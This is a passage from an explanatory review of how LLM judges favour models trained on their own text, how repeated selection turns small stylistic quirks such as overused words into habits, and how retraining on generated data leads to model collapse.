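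The score can't show which judge is at fault. If one judge split the wins evenly while the other gave its own student 70%, the score would still be about 21%. The score also doesn't include a human verdict. A positive score means that each judge rates its own student higher than the other judge does, but one of them could still be right about which student is better.

### A large effect in some pairs and none in others

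Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B separately on each set of answers, starting from versions with only pre-training because a chat version might already have learned from another model's text. The three generators then compared the fine-tuned models' answers to the 500 questions in Arena-Hard and the 805 in AlpacaEval 2.0. The team later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the experiment.

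| Generators that also judged | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini and Claude | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama and Claude | −3.5% | 0.9% |

These are averages over the two benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, the scores for GPT-4o with Gemini and for Llama with Gemini differed clearly from zero, while those for GPT-4o with Llama did not. Effects were similar in Chinese, where a Qwen3-8B student scored 32.1%, against 25.7% in English. But the exact values depend on the judge's instructions. Rewording the Arena-Hard prompt raised one score from 28.7% to 38.7%, so a difference of a few points between two conditions means little.

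Every pair with a score near zero includes Llama, which may have little bias towards its students. Three annotators compared the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Relative to their verdicts, Gemini favoured its students most and Llama least. Treating each score as the sum of the two judges' separate biases gives the same order. For the Mistral students, Gemini would contribute about 20 points, GPT-4o about 4 and Llama about −4, which explains how Llama can score near zero with GPT-4o but 16.4% with Gemini. This method doesn't work for Claude, though. Its score with GPT-4o would predict about 27% with Gemini, but the actual score is 11.8%.

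GPT-4o and Llama may also have similar preferences. If both reward the same habits, they will pick the same winner, and any bias they share will cancel out of the score. A score near zero would then not mean that either judge is neutral. Similar preferences could come from shared training data. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) warns that most leading models may already have been distilled from one another. If Llama had learned from GPT text, it would not be an unrelated judge of GPT-4o's student.

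### What makes the effect larger or smaller

To save money, Li and colleagues ran most of their follow-up tests only on the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, a pair with a large effect. They first varied how closely the judge was related to the generator.

| Relation between generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's text, new prompts | 22.3% |
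| Generator trained on the judge's text, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Same family and series (GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, for example) | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series (GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example) | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, GPT-4o's first student wrote the training data for a second student, which GPT-4o then judged. The tests used the same setup for Gemini. The extra generation hardly reduced the leakage. A company that buys text generated by a small open model could therefore have a leakage problem with a judge it has never used to generate anything, and it could detect the problem only by tracing the data's lineage.

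The drop to 2.8% for older models from the same family is harder to interpret because GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro are weaker judges. A judge that often guesses moves every win rate towards 50%, which pushes the leakage score towards zero whether or not the judge is biased.

Leakage also rose with the share of training data that came from the related generator. The researchers set that share at 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% by replacing the rest of the 30,000 examples with human-written answers or with answers from a mixture of other models. They found no clear threshold below which leakage disappeared. Mixing in human text should therefore reduce the bias but may not remove it.

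The training method seems to make a large difference, with a score of 23.6% for supervised fine-tuning and 5.2% for DPO, though the two runs also differed in what the related model supplied. In the fine-tuning run, it wrote the answers that the student learned to copy. In the DPO run, the student first learned from human-written examples, and GPT-4o or Gemini then only chose the better of two answers to each prompt. The low DPO score is evidence that a student picks up less from a judge's choices than from a generator's prose, but not that DPO would be safe if the related model had also written the answers. Still, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that students picked up a teacher's value preferences from nothing but its labels on ordinary tasks. When Li and colleagues put four of the generator's answers in the student's prompt without training on them, the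 score was −2.7%.

Smaller students generally had higher leakage scores. Among Llama 3 models, leakage fell from 26.8% with 1 billion parameters to 23.4% with 8 billion, and among Qwen3 models it fell from 31.8% with 0.6 billion to 25.6% with 14 billion. The decline is modest and uneven, and the highest score, 35.4%, came from a mid-sized Qwen2.5 model. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly learn features that recur in every answer, such as the format, but they did not test this.

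Subjective questions produced more leakage than objective ones. One sentence in the paper has this reversed, but the paper's data and conclusion both support it. Mathematics had the least leakage, while writing and programming had more. Verdicts that judges justified by fairness showed more leakage than those they justified by completeness. GPT-4o, one of the judges under test, sorted the questions and reasons into these categories, so the boundaries are approximate. For the repair company, the result suggests that leakage is a greater concern when a judge rates how clear or friendly an answer is than when it checks a washer size.

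### Judges reward a style they do not recognise

Li and colleagues found that judges could not reliably recognise their own students' writing, so recognition probably doesn't explain why judges favour their students. When asked to pick out their student's answers, either from single answers or from pairs, the judges were right between 29.8% and 53.2% of the time, no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. In contrast, several studies have linked a judge's preference for its own text to its ability to recognise that text. A warning in the prompt not to favour related models is unlikely to help a judge that can't identify them.

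Although the judges can't identify which student wrote an answer, the text contains enough information to do so. BERT, a small language model from 2018, learned to pick the right student from the three 82.4% of the time, compared with about 33% by chance.

The researchers then tried to remove it by having Qwen3-8B rewrite the students' answers, neutralising style, format or wording one at a time while keeping the meaning. Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5 as judge because Google had withdrawn the older model by then.

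| Answers shown to the judges | GPT-4o and Gemini | Llama and Gemini | GPT-4o and Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% | 2.3% |
| Style neutralised | 9.0% | 14.6% | 3.3% |
| Format neutralised | 9.8% | 14.5% | 1.9% |
| Wording neutralised | 11.2% | 18.2% | 2.4% |

This is the best evidence for the mechanism. Neutralising style roughly halved leakage for one pair but cut it by less than a quarter for the other, so most of the second pair's leakage either has another cause or comes from stylistic traits that the rewriting didn't remove. As in the rewriting test by Chen and colleagues, some of the reduction may have occurred because rewriting blurred differences in quality.

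*Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to trace a student model's teacher, supports the idea that style passes through training. It found that students reproduce their teachers' part-of-speech patterns (characteristic sequences such as adjective, noun, verb). Overlap in the words themselves was an unreliable clue to the teacher, which fits the smaller effect of neutralising wording in the leakage experiment.

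### Correcting the judge or replacing it

Li and colleagues tested five corrections on comparisons that people had already labelled. They used GPT-4 as the judge and measured its error bias:

$$\frac{\text{judge picks target, people pick other}}{\text{people pick other}} - \frac{\text{judge picks other, people pick target}}{\text{people pick target}}$$

The target is the answer the judge is likely to favour. Suppose people prefer the target in 100 comparisons and the other answer in another 100. If the judge wrongly picks the target 30 times and wrongly picks the other answer 12 times, its error bias is 30 minus 12, or 18 percentage points. A judge that makes many mistakes but splits them evenly between the two answers has an error bias of zero.

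GPT-4's error bias was initially 17.8. Telling the model to be impartial raised it slightly, to 18.3, and paraphrasing raised it to 18.7. Having the model reason step by step lowered it only to 15.6. A fourth correction estimated a single bias from the judge's probabilities on held-out comparisons and subtracted it from every comparison, which raised the error bias to 20.7. Only contextual calibration helped much, reducing the error bias to 7.3. It estimates a separate correction for each kind of comparison from similar held-out examples. The bias varies with the type of question, which may explain why a single correction failed.

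The 7.3 figure comes from one judge, and the paper describes its test pairs in two ways. According to the main text, one answer in each pair came from a model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna, but according to the appendix, GPT-4 wrote one answer and its student wrote the other. If the appendix is right, the experiment measured something closer to self-preference, and contextual calibration has not yet been properly tested against leakage.

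Liu and colleagues correct the judge's training data instead. They use a second model, which isn't biased towards GPT-4's answers, to help discard doubtful verdicts. This model then looks for serious flaws in both answers and revises GPT-4's explanations to reflect them. They report that the judge became less biased towards GPT-4 and maintained its accuracy on six benchmarks.

A simpler approach is to use one judge for training and an unrelated one for the final grade. Nahhas, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking*, did this for a system that ranks children's stories by how well they reflect a given culture. They trained the system on scores from a Llama model and graded it with a Yi model that played no part in training, tuning or choosing between versions. The best system scored 0.771 on a measure of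 ranking quality, compared with 0.571 for a random order, so the gains from training on one judge's scores also showed up in an unrelated judge's grades. The experiment doesn't measure how much leakage the separation prevented.

Separating judges from the models they grade works only if the rule also covers the source of the training data. *CoEval* (2026), a system for ranking models without labelled data, drops every judge from the same vendor as the model under test. This prevents judges from favouring models from their own family, but it would still allow GPT-4o to grade a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's text. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a study of very small distilled models, is stricter and excludes judges from both the teacher's family and the student's. Its three judges, from Google, NVIDIA and Mistral, compare each summary with the full source article and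 never with the teacher's answer. The researchers trust a finding only if it holds under each judge alone.

Evaluating a model with a different judge from the one used in training does not guarantee independence. In machine translation, *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) describes the same problem with automatic quality metrics, whose scores for a model become unreliable once developers have used them to filter its training data or tune it. The paper shows that the distortion also affects metrics correlated with the one used, so the usual remedy of switching to a second metric may not work.

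### Do people see the same improvement?

The leakage score contains no human verdict, so it may measure only a difference in preferences between two judges. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) reports a related case from search that includes human labels. Umbrela, a model judge, reordered the results of systems from a 2024 retrieval competition. Twelve of the reordered systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 when Umbrela graded them, but between 0.68 and 0.72 on the same measure with human labels. Among the reordered systems, people and Umbrela disagreed about which of two was better in 18% of cases, more than twice the rate for the original systems.

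Reordering also improved the systems according to the human labels. A judge's influence can therefore produce a real improvement and also inflate the score, so agreement between the judge and the human labels that a system improved does not confirm the size of the gain. The inflation is probably larger here than when a judge influences a model through training, because Umbrela selected the results it later graded.

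### Old models, few known pairs and the null results

The models in the main leakage experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and no later study seems to have repeated the whole design with current models. Evidence from public leaderboards is also limited because, as Li and colleagues explain, few teacher and student pairs are publicly documented. They compared AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 is the judge, with LMArena, where people vote. GPT-4 ranked three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than human voters did, and ranked itself one place higher. Such small shifts in four models could have many causes.

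Better detection of distillation could supply more teacher-student pairs. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* identifies a student's likely teacher by using the student's base model as a reference. Its tests include six models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The method needs access to the base model, so it suits open models better than commercial ones.

Some studies have looked for related effects and found none. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) had a language model rewrite passages and found that a judge from the same family did not rate the rewritten versions as more relevant. Relevance to a question is fairly objective, so leakage should be weak there too. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used a judge's feedback to improve an agent's prompt. On 12 new tasks, an in-family judge measured a gain of 0.069, while Claude Opus 4.8, from another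 family, measured 0.129. Leakage would have made the in-family judge's measured gain the larger one. But this method changes only the prompt, and Li and colleagues also found no leakage without training.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (October 2026) reports the most relevant null result with current models, from its dental hygiene coach. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 4,000 practice scenarios with feedback, and two small models, one Granite and one Qwen, were trained on 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then scored the trained models on seven qualities. If training on Claude-written data made a Claude judge favor the resulting models, Claude's scores should have risen relative to GPT's as the training set grew.

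The predicted change did not appear consistently. On correctness, scored from 0 to 1, Claude's lead over GPT grew from 0.059 to 0.168 for the Qwen student but shrank from 0.200 to 0.148 for the Granite student. Across the 14 combinations of student and quality, three changes were significant in the predicted direction and six in the opposite direction, and no quality showed the predicted change in both students.

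This result is evidence against leakage that grows steadily with the amount of data, but it does little to show whether leakage exists. Every student had learned from Claude, so there was no unrelated student to compare with, and 1,000 examples may have been enough to teach Claude's style. The researchers trained each version only once, and no dental expert graded the answers. The judges also used Claude's feedback as the reference answer for correctness and completeness, so GPT may have rewarded resemblance to Claude too, and comparing the two judges could not reveal this. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical students on Claude's text and on GPT's, have both models compare the students' answers, and have experts grade the same answers.

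## How repeated selection turns a small artifact into a habit

In the leakage experiments, researchers trained each student once and then graded it. Many developers instead repeat a cycle in which the trained model writes new answers, a judge picks the best, and the next model trains on those. If the judge scores answers with a certain phrase slightly higher, each new model uses the phrase more than the last, and the next round of selection increases its use again. Suppose that 1% of the repair company's answers end with "your tap will thank you", and that its judge rates such answers slightly above plain ones. A plumber who read a sample would find nothing to correct, but within a few dozen rounds the phrase could appear in most answers.

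### The selection rule

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out the mathematics of such a loop. They had image services such as Midjourney in mind, where a user picks one of four pictures and the picked ones later turn up in public training sets. The result covers any kind of output. One round has three steps:

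1. The current model writes $K$ outputs, independently of one another.
2. A user or a judge keeps one of them. The chance of keeping output $x_k$ is $e^{r(x_k)} / \sum_j e^{r(x_j)}$, where $r$ is the reward, a number for how much the judge likes an output.
3. Developers train the next model on the kept outputs.

The selection weight of an output $x$ is $e^{r(x)}$. If one answer has weight 1.5 and the only other answer has weight 1, the judge keeps the first answer 60% of the time.

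Let $p_t(x)$ be the probability that the model of round $t$ writes output $x$. If the next model reproduces the kept data exactly, then

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + V}\right]$$

The output can appear in any of the $K$ positions, which gives the factor $K$, and it then has to win against $K-1$ competitors. Their total selection weight is $V$, which varies from draw to draw, so the formula takes an average. When $K$ is large, $V$ is close to $K$ times the average weight, and the rule becomes

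$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

The denominator is the same for every output, so it cancels when one compares two of them. After $t$ rounds,

$$\frac{p_t(x)}{p_t(y)} = \frac{p_0(x)}{p_0(y)}\;e^{\,t\,(r(x)-r(y))}$$

A small advantage therefore compounds like interest.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback has a similar solution. Its usual objective rewards high scores and penalises distance from the starting model with strength $\beta$, and its optimum is proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$. Ferbach and colleagues point out that $t$ rounds of selection with large $K$ are equivalent to one such optimisation with $\beta = 1/t$. DPO has the same optimum, so a single run with $\beta = 0.1$ could in principle shift a model as far as ten rounds of selection and retraining. A habit can therefore grow before any model has trained on its predecessor's text.

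Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the average selection weight rises every round, by an amount that depends on how much the weights vary:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

Here $r_*$ is the highest reward that the starting model's outputs can receive. Over many rounds, the average approaches $e^{r_*}$ and the variance falls to zero. If the starting model produces top-reward outputs with some positive probability, the final model produces only those outputs, in the same relative proportions as the starting model did. If the judge rewarded only the phrase about the tap, every answer would eventually end with it. The advice before it would stay as varied as it was among the starting model's answers that had the phrase.

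In one experiment, researchers retrained an image generator for ten rounds, each time keeping 2,500 of 50,000 images. When the reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that an image showed a plane, the model ended up generating only planes. A second reward favoured images that the classifier was confident about, whatever their class. Some of the ten classes still grew more common than others, because the classifier was more confident about them.

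### A phrase in 1% of answers

In the repair company example, suppose an answer with the phrase has 1.5 times the selection weight of an answer without it. The odds of the phrase appearing start at 1 to 99 and, when $K$ is large, grow by a factor of 1.5 each round. After ten rounds, they have grown by a factor of $1.5^{10} \approx 57.7$, and the phrase appears in about 37% of answers.

With $K = 2$ selection is gentler. Let $a$ be the share of answers with the phrase. The kept answer has it if both candidates do, with probability $a^2$, or if only one does and that one wins, with probability $2a(1-a) \times 0.6$. Adding these gives

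$$a' = 1.2a - 0.2a^2$$

and ten rounds take the share from 1% to about 5.9%. The company has four answers to each prompt, so its own case falls in between.

| Round | $K = 2$ | $K = 4$ | Large $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| 10 | 5.9% | 15% | 37% |
| 20 | 29% | 79% | 97% |

The growth is hard to notice early on. With $K = 2$, the first round adds only 0.2 percentage points, while a round that starts at 50% adds 5. This matches the formula for the average weight, because the variance is small when nearly all answers are plain and largest when half of them have the phrase. The share may be growing at close to its maximum rate by the time a user complains.

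Real training departs from this arithmetic because a model doesn't reproduce its data exactly, a judge's preferences vary with the prompt, and chance matters when a phrase is rare. Among 1,000 kept answers, a phrase with a 1% rate appears about ten times, and a rarer one could disappear by chance.

Reference data, meaning text from outside the loop, slows the growth. If half of each round's training data is reference data in which the phrase appears at 1%, the share with $K = 2$ follows

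$$a' = 0.5 \times 0.01 + 0.5\,(1.2a - 0.2a^2)$$

and settles near 1.25%. Smaller amounts of reference data help much less. With 20%, the share settles near 4.3%, and with 10% it climbs, over dozens of rounds, to about 46%. The reason for the jump is that selection multiplies a rare phrase by 1.2 each round while dilution multiplies it by the selected share of the data. With 20% reference data the product is 0.96, so the phrase depends on the reference data for its survival. With 10% it is 1.08, and the phrase grows by itself until plain answers become scarce.

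Stronger selection needs more reference data. With large $K$ and half reference data, the phrase settles near 1.9%, but it grows out of control if the share of reference data falls below one third, rather than one sixth. Ferbach and colleagues prove a general guarantee: the model stays within a fixed distance of the reference distribution as long as selected outputs make up less than $1/K$ of the data, or less than a quarter for the company's four answers per prompt. In their image experiment, training on two thirds reference data kept the ten classes at roughly equal frequency while the average reward still rose.

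### Copying without choosing

With $K = 1$ there is no selection, so the formula leaves the distribution unchanged. Imitation alone should therefore preserve a habit without strengthening it. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this on language models in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or a mystical tone. Each model then wrote the training data for the next, with no filter or judge in between.

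The traits mostly persisted or faded. In trials that used free-form documents as training data, only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification, which the researchers defined as a rise of at least 15 points out of 100 from the fourth round onward. Amplification was also rare in the chat experiments, and small changes could stop it. One trait grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples but faded when it had trained on 26. Roe and colleagues also took one run in which a trait had grown and repeated it ten times with new random seeds, and the trait grew in none of the repeats. When traits did grow, the text usually became incoherent, in one case turning into strings of lucky emoji.

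Preference training, by contrast, made traits grow across a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme, and the answers often stayed readable. In each DPO round, the chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, as if users always preferred the newer version. The traits grew when each round continued from the previous round's weights, but growth mostly stopped if each round restarted from the original weights.

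The choice of pairs helps to explain why restarting worked. Training on them pushes a model in the direction that leads from the original to the latest version. If the model starts at the original, it ends up roughly where the latest version already is, but if it starts at the latest version, it moves further in the same direction. Restarting would probably protect the repair company less, because its judge picks among the latest model's own answers. The kept data therefore contains more of the phrase than that model produces, whatever weights the next model starts from.

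The experiments used small datasets, with a few hundred examples or fewer in many runs, and a small GPT model scored the traits. They are still good evidence that retraining on generated text does not by itself make every quirk keep growing. Over many generations, though, training on unfiltered output can lead to model collapse.

### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) describes the best-documented case of this in a commercial system. Beginning with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI first investigated in November 2025, after users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%,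 but the increases did not look alarming at the time.

Under the selection rule, even a weak incentive is enough to cause a 175% rise. Ten rounds with large $K$ would produce it if an answer with creature words had only 1.11 times the weight of one without them.

Mentions of creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that they were concentrated in responses using Nerdy, one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. The Nerdy system prompt asked for a playful mentor who enjoys the world's strangeness, so some of the difference would have existed without any special training.

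To look for a cause in training, OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. The preference was therefore widespread, but OpenAI doesn't report its size, which is needed to apply the selection rule.

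The reward applied only when the model was playing the Nerdy character. But during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. A model uses the same weights for every personality, so a change trained in one setting can show up in others. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours playful style, and some of the rewarded examples contain creature words. These words become more common in the model's outputs during training. Some of those outputs go into supervised fine-tuning data, and the model trained on that data produces the words even more readily.

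A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found other verbal tics involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words then became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. It also removed the reward and filtered out training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5's training had begun before anyone knew the cause, so these changes came too late for it. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. For Codex, OpenAI added a standing instruction never to mention such creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

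The evidence that the reward favoured creature words is strong, because the audit compared answers to the same tasks. But OpenAI does not say what computed the reward. It could have been a language model with a rubric, a reward model trained on human choices, or something else, so the case does not establish that a model judge was at fault.

OpenAI also doesn't measure how much the reuse of outputs contributed. The goblin habit could have spread to other personalities within a single reinforcement learning run, without any reuse. GPT-5.5 may have acquired it from its fine-tuning data, from the reward itself, or from both. A direct test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their fine-tuning data includes the creature examples, then compare how often each mentions goblins. OpenAI reports no such comparison, nor any figures for a model trained entirely after the repairs.

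### When tastes change too

The selection rule assumes that the judge's preferences stay fixed. People's tastes may instead shift towards what they see every day. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, add this to the model. They describe each output by a list of features, such as its topic or tone, and describe users' tastes by a list $w$ of the same length. The reward is higher the more closely the two lists match. After each round, tastes move a little towards the average output of the new model:

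$$w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,w_t + \beta\,\bar{\varphi}(p_{t+1})$$

Here $\bar{\varphi}(p_{t+1})$ is the average of the new model's features, and $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO) is the speed at which tastes adapt.

If users' tastes stay fixed, the outputs with the highest reward eventually take over. But if tastes shift and there is no reference data, any kind of output can take over completely, provided it has a large enough early lead in both how common it is and how well it suits current tastes. Users end up preferring that kind, so their final taste doesn't show that they would have chosen this outcome at the start.

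Under this model, when 99% of the repair company's answers are plain, users get used to plain answers and their tastes move away from the phrase. The phrase could die out if tastes adapt quickly. But if selection first makes it common enough, familiarity would then help to keep it.

Wei and colleagues tested their model on an image generator for 20 rounds. When the simulated users initially preferred planes, planes rose from about 10% of images to over 95%, and when they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate. With 90% reference data in every round, all ten classes stayed near their original shares under either initial preference.

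These experiments barely test the effect of shifting tastes. The adaptation speed was 0.01, so after 20 rounds the initial preference still had 82% of its weight, and fixed tastes would also have led to planes or cats. No real users took part. The researchers also prove that enough reference data leads to one stable outcome from any starting point, but with the selection strength they used, this guarantee would apply only if selected outputs made up less than about one ten-billionth of the training data. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the stability they saw in the experiment with 10%.

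The choice of reference data also mattered. The researchers wanted four of the ten classes to keep at least 8% of the images each. When the reference data was an even mixture of all ten classes and made up half the training data, those four kept between 5.9% and 7.7% each. A mixture that favoured the four classes kept each above 8% while making up only a third of the training data.

### Words and phrases that models overuse

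Goblins attracted attention because they are odd, but most habits of this kind involve ordinary words. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and Instruct versions of a small Llama model continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The Instruct version had been through preference training. The verb "underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the base model's text and 124.9 times in the Instruct model's, a 29-fold increase. "Nuanced" rose about 84-fold, but the base figure rests on only one or two occurrences.

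The researchers then tested whether raters prefer inflated words. They made 30 pairs of abstracts with similar content and length, one with many of these words and one with few. They showed the pairs to people from English-speaking countries, 90% in Africa and 10% in Southeast Asia, because AI companies often recruit raters in the Global South. Raters preferred the version with more inflated words in 52.4% of 4,039 ratings, which gives it 1.10 times the weight of the other version under the selection rule.

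Ten rounds of selection with large $K$ at that weight would make a rare word about 2.6 times as common, and a 29-fold increase would take about 35 rounds. Either the preferences in Meta's own data were stronger, or training applied much more selection pressure than ten rounds would, or another part of the Instruct model's training contributed. The preference is also uncertain. Juzek and Ward report it as highly significant, but their test treats every rating as independent although each person gave many. Their regression that accounts for differences between people and between pairs has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which puts the preference only 1.5 standard errors above 50%.

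A construction can spread the way a word does. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) counted the phrase "rather than" in research papers on language processing. Its rate rose from 0.13 per 1,000 words in 2019 to 0.99 in 2026, while "instead of" became less common. They also had models write whole papers from real titles and abstracts. For the 2026 titles, GPT-4o used "rather than" 0.28 times per 1,000 words and GPT-6-sol used it 2.24 times.

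Their explanation is that preference training compares answers one pair at a time. A phrase that contrasts a claim with a rejected alternative can make a single answer seem careful, and the rater doesn't see how often it recurs across answers. Several results support this. In open preference datasets, raters and open reward models both favour answers with the construction. UltraFeedback offers a better test because its makers randomly assigned each answer an instruction, such as to be helpful or honest. The instruction to be honest made the phrase more common.

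Zamaraeva and colleagues found evidence against the explanation in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of its training. The phrase was no more common after preference training than before it. A preference in the data does not always become a habit in the model, and the researchers suspect that the commercial laboratories' own data and objectives matter.

A developer who used the 2026 papers as reference data for human writing would put "rather than" back into every round at seven times its 2019 rate. Many of those papers were probably written with a model's help, so the data is no longer fully independent of model output.

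*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,000 pieces of creative writing by Google's Gemma 3 12B with human text. The name "Elara" was 85,513 times as frequent in the model's stories. That figure is inflated because the paper compared single words with general text, where the name hardly ever appears. It compared three-word phrases with human fiction, and one about a heart hammering against ribs was still 1,192 times as frequent in the model's stories. Models from the same family overused similar words, but these words differed between families.

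Some word preferences appear across languages. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) describes a study by Juzek of GPT-4.1 in 34 languages, which found that the model overused a verb meaning roughly "emphasize" in 24 of them. If preference training took place mostly in English, a preference for such words might have carried over from English to the other languages.

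Model judges can reward such habits more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared the choices of reward models and language-model judges with human choices on answers altered to be longer, vaguer, more flattering or fuller of jargon. The reward models disagreed with people most on vagueness and jargon, where their error was above 50%. Their error was about 15% on structure, such as the use of lists. Replacing human raters with a model judge could therefore strengthen selection for some artifacts while leaving it about the same for others.

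### Do different models give the same answers?

Selection for the highest reward should also make answers more alike. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 models answer 100 open-ended prompts 50 times each. They measured similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers by different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

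These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good, varied answers would be. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same prompt that expressed clearly different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also had a similarity above 0.8, so much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, however, so some of the effect remains.

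In a closer look at the metaphors, 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 newer models mentioned a river. The rest were spread over many less common images, such as a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. Changing the prompt made the answers more varied, so the less common ideas were still available in at least some models.

Neither study shows that selection caused the sameness. Neither collected human answers to the same prompts, and people might well choose rivers too. Jiang and colleagues mention shared training data and contamination with synthetic text as other possible causes. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence for one mechanism that does fit the selection rule, which is that annotators favour more typical answers even when the alternatives are equally correct. It also notes that sameness is not inevitable, since some models give answers more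 varied than the human data they should match.

### Removing one habit can strengthen another

Once developers have identified a habit, they can train against it. Paech and colleagues collected the points where Gemma was about to write a phrase from a list of overused ones, and trained it to prefer several alternatives there. This removed 83% to 92% of the listed phrases and kept writing quality within 1% of the original. Ordinary DPO on the same examples removed 80% to 82% and lowered writing quality by 6 to 15 points. Such lists contain only known habits, so the production team in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) keeps updating the features it tracks in its training data and models.

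Correcting one bias can also shift selection towards others. If a judge favours long answers because they look thorough, a length penalty doesn't remove its preference for apparent thoroughness. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias tends to have this effect in training, and names flattery and expressed confidence as the most likely substitutes for length. Rubrics can also create the original pressure towards longer answers. In one set of rubrics that the paper cites, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward the presence of something, and longer answers met more of these criteria.

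Zamaraeva and colleagues saw a similar shift when models revised their own papers in response to a critical review. For the 2026 titles, GPT-6-sol used "rather than" less often after revision, down from 2.24 to 1.89 times per 1,000 words. It used the related pattern "X, not Y" more often, up from 1.42 to 1.94, so the two together became slightly more common. The model seldom swapped one form for the other within a sentence, and most of the new contrasts appeared elsewhere in the text.

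## Retraining over many generations, with and without a filter

Even without the selection that amplifies artifacts, a retraining loop can lose rare content by chance, because every training set is finite. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the repair company's answers concerns lead pipes, and that each new model trains on 1,000 answers by the previous one, with no judge choosing among them. The chance that a training set contains nothing about lead pipes is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If that happens, no later model can learn the subject from the loop. Otherwise, the subject can still be lost in a later round, and the chance that it has disappeared after ten rounds is about 84%.

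### When each generation replaces the last

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made this problem widely known as model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses rare content, the "tails" of the distribution. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. The paper gives three causes: samples are finite, which is enough by itself to cause collapse; a model may be unable to represent the true distribution; and training may fail to find the best version of the model.

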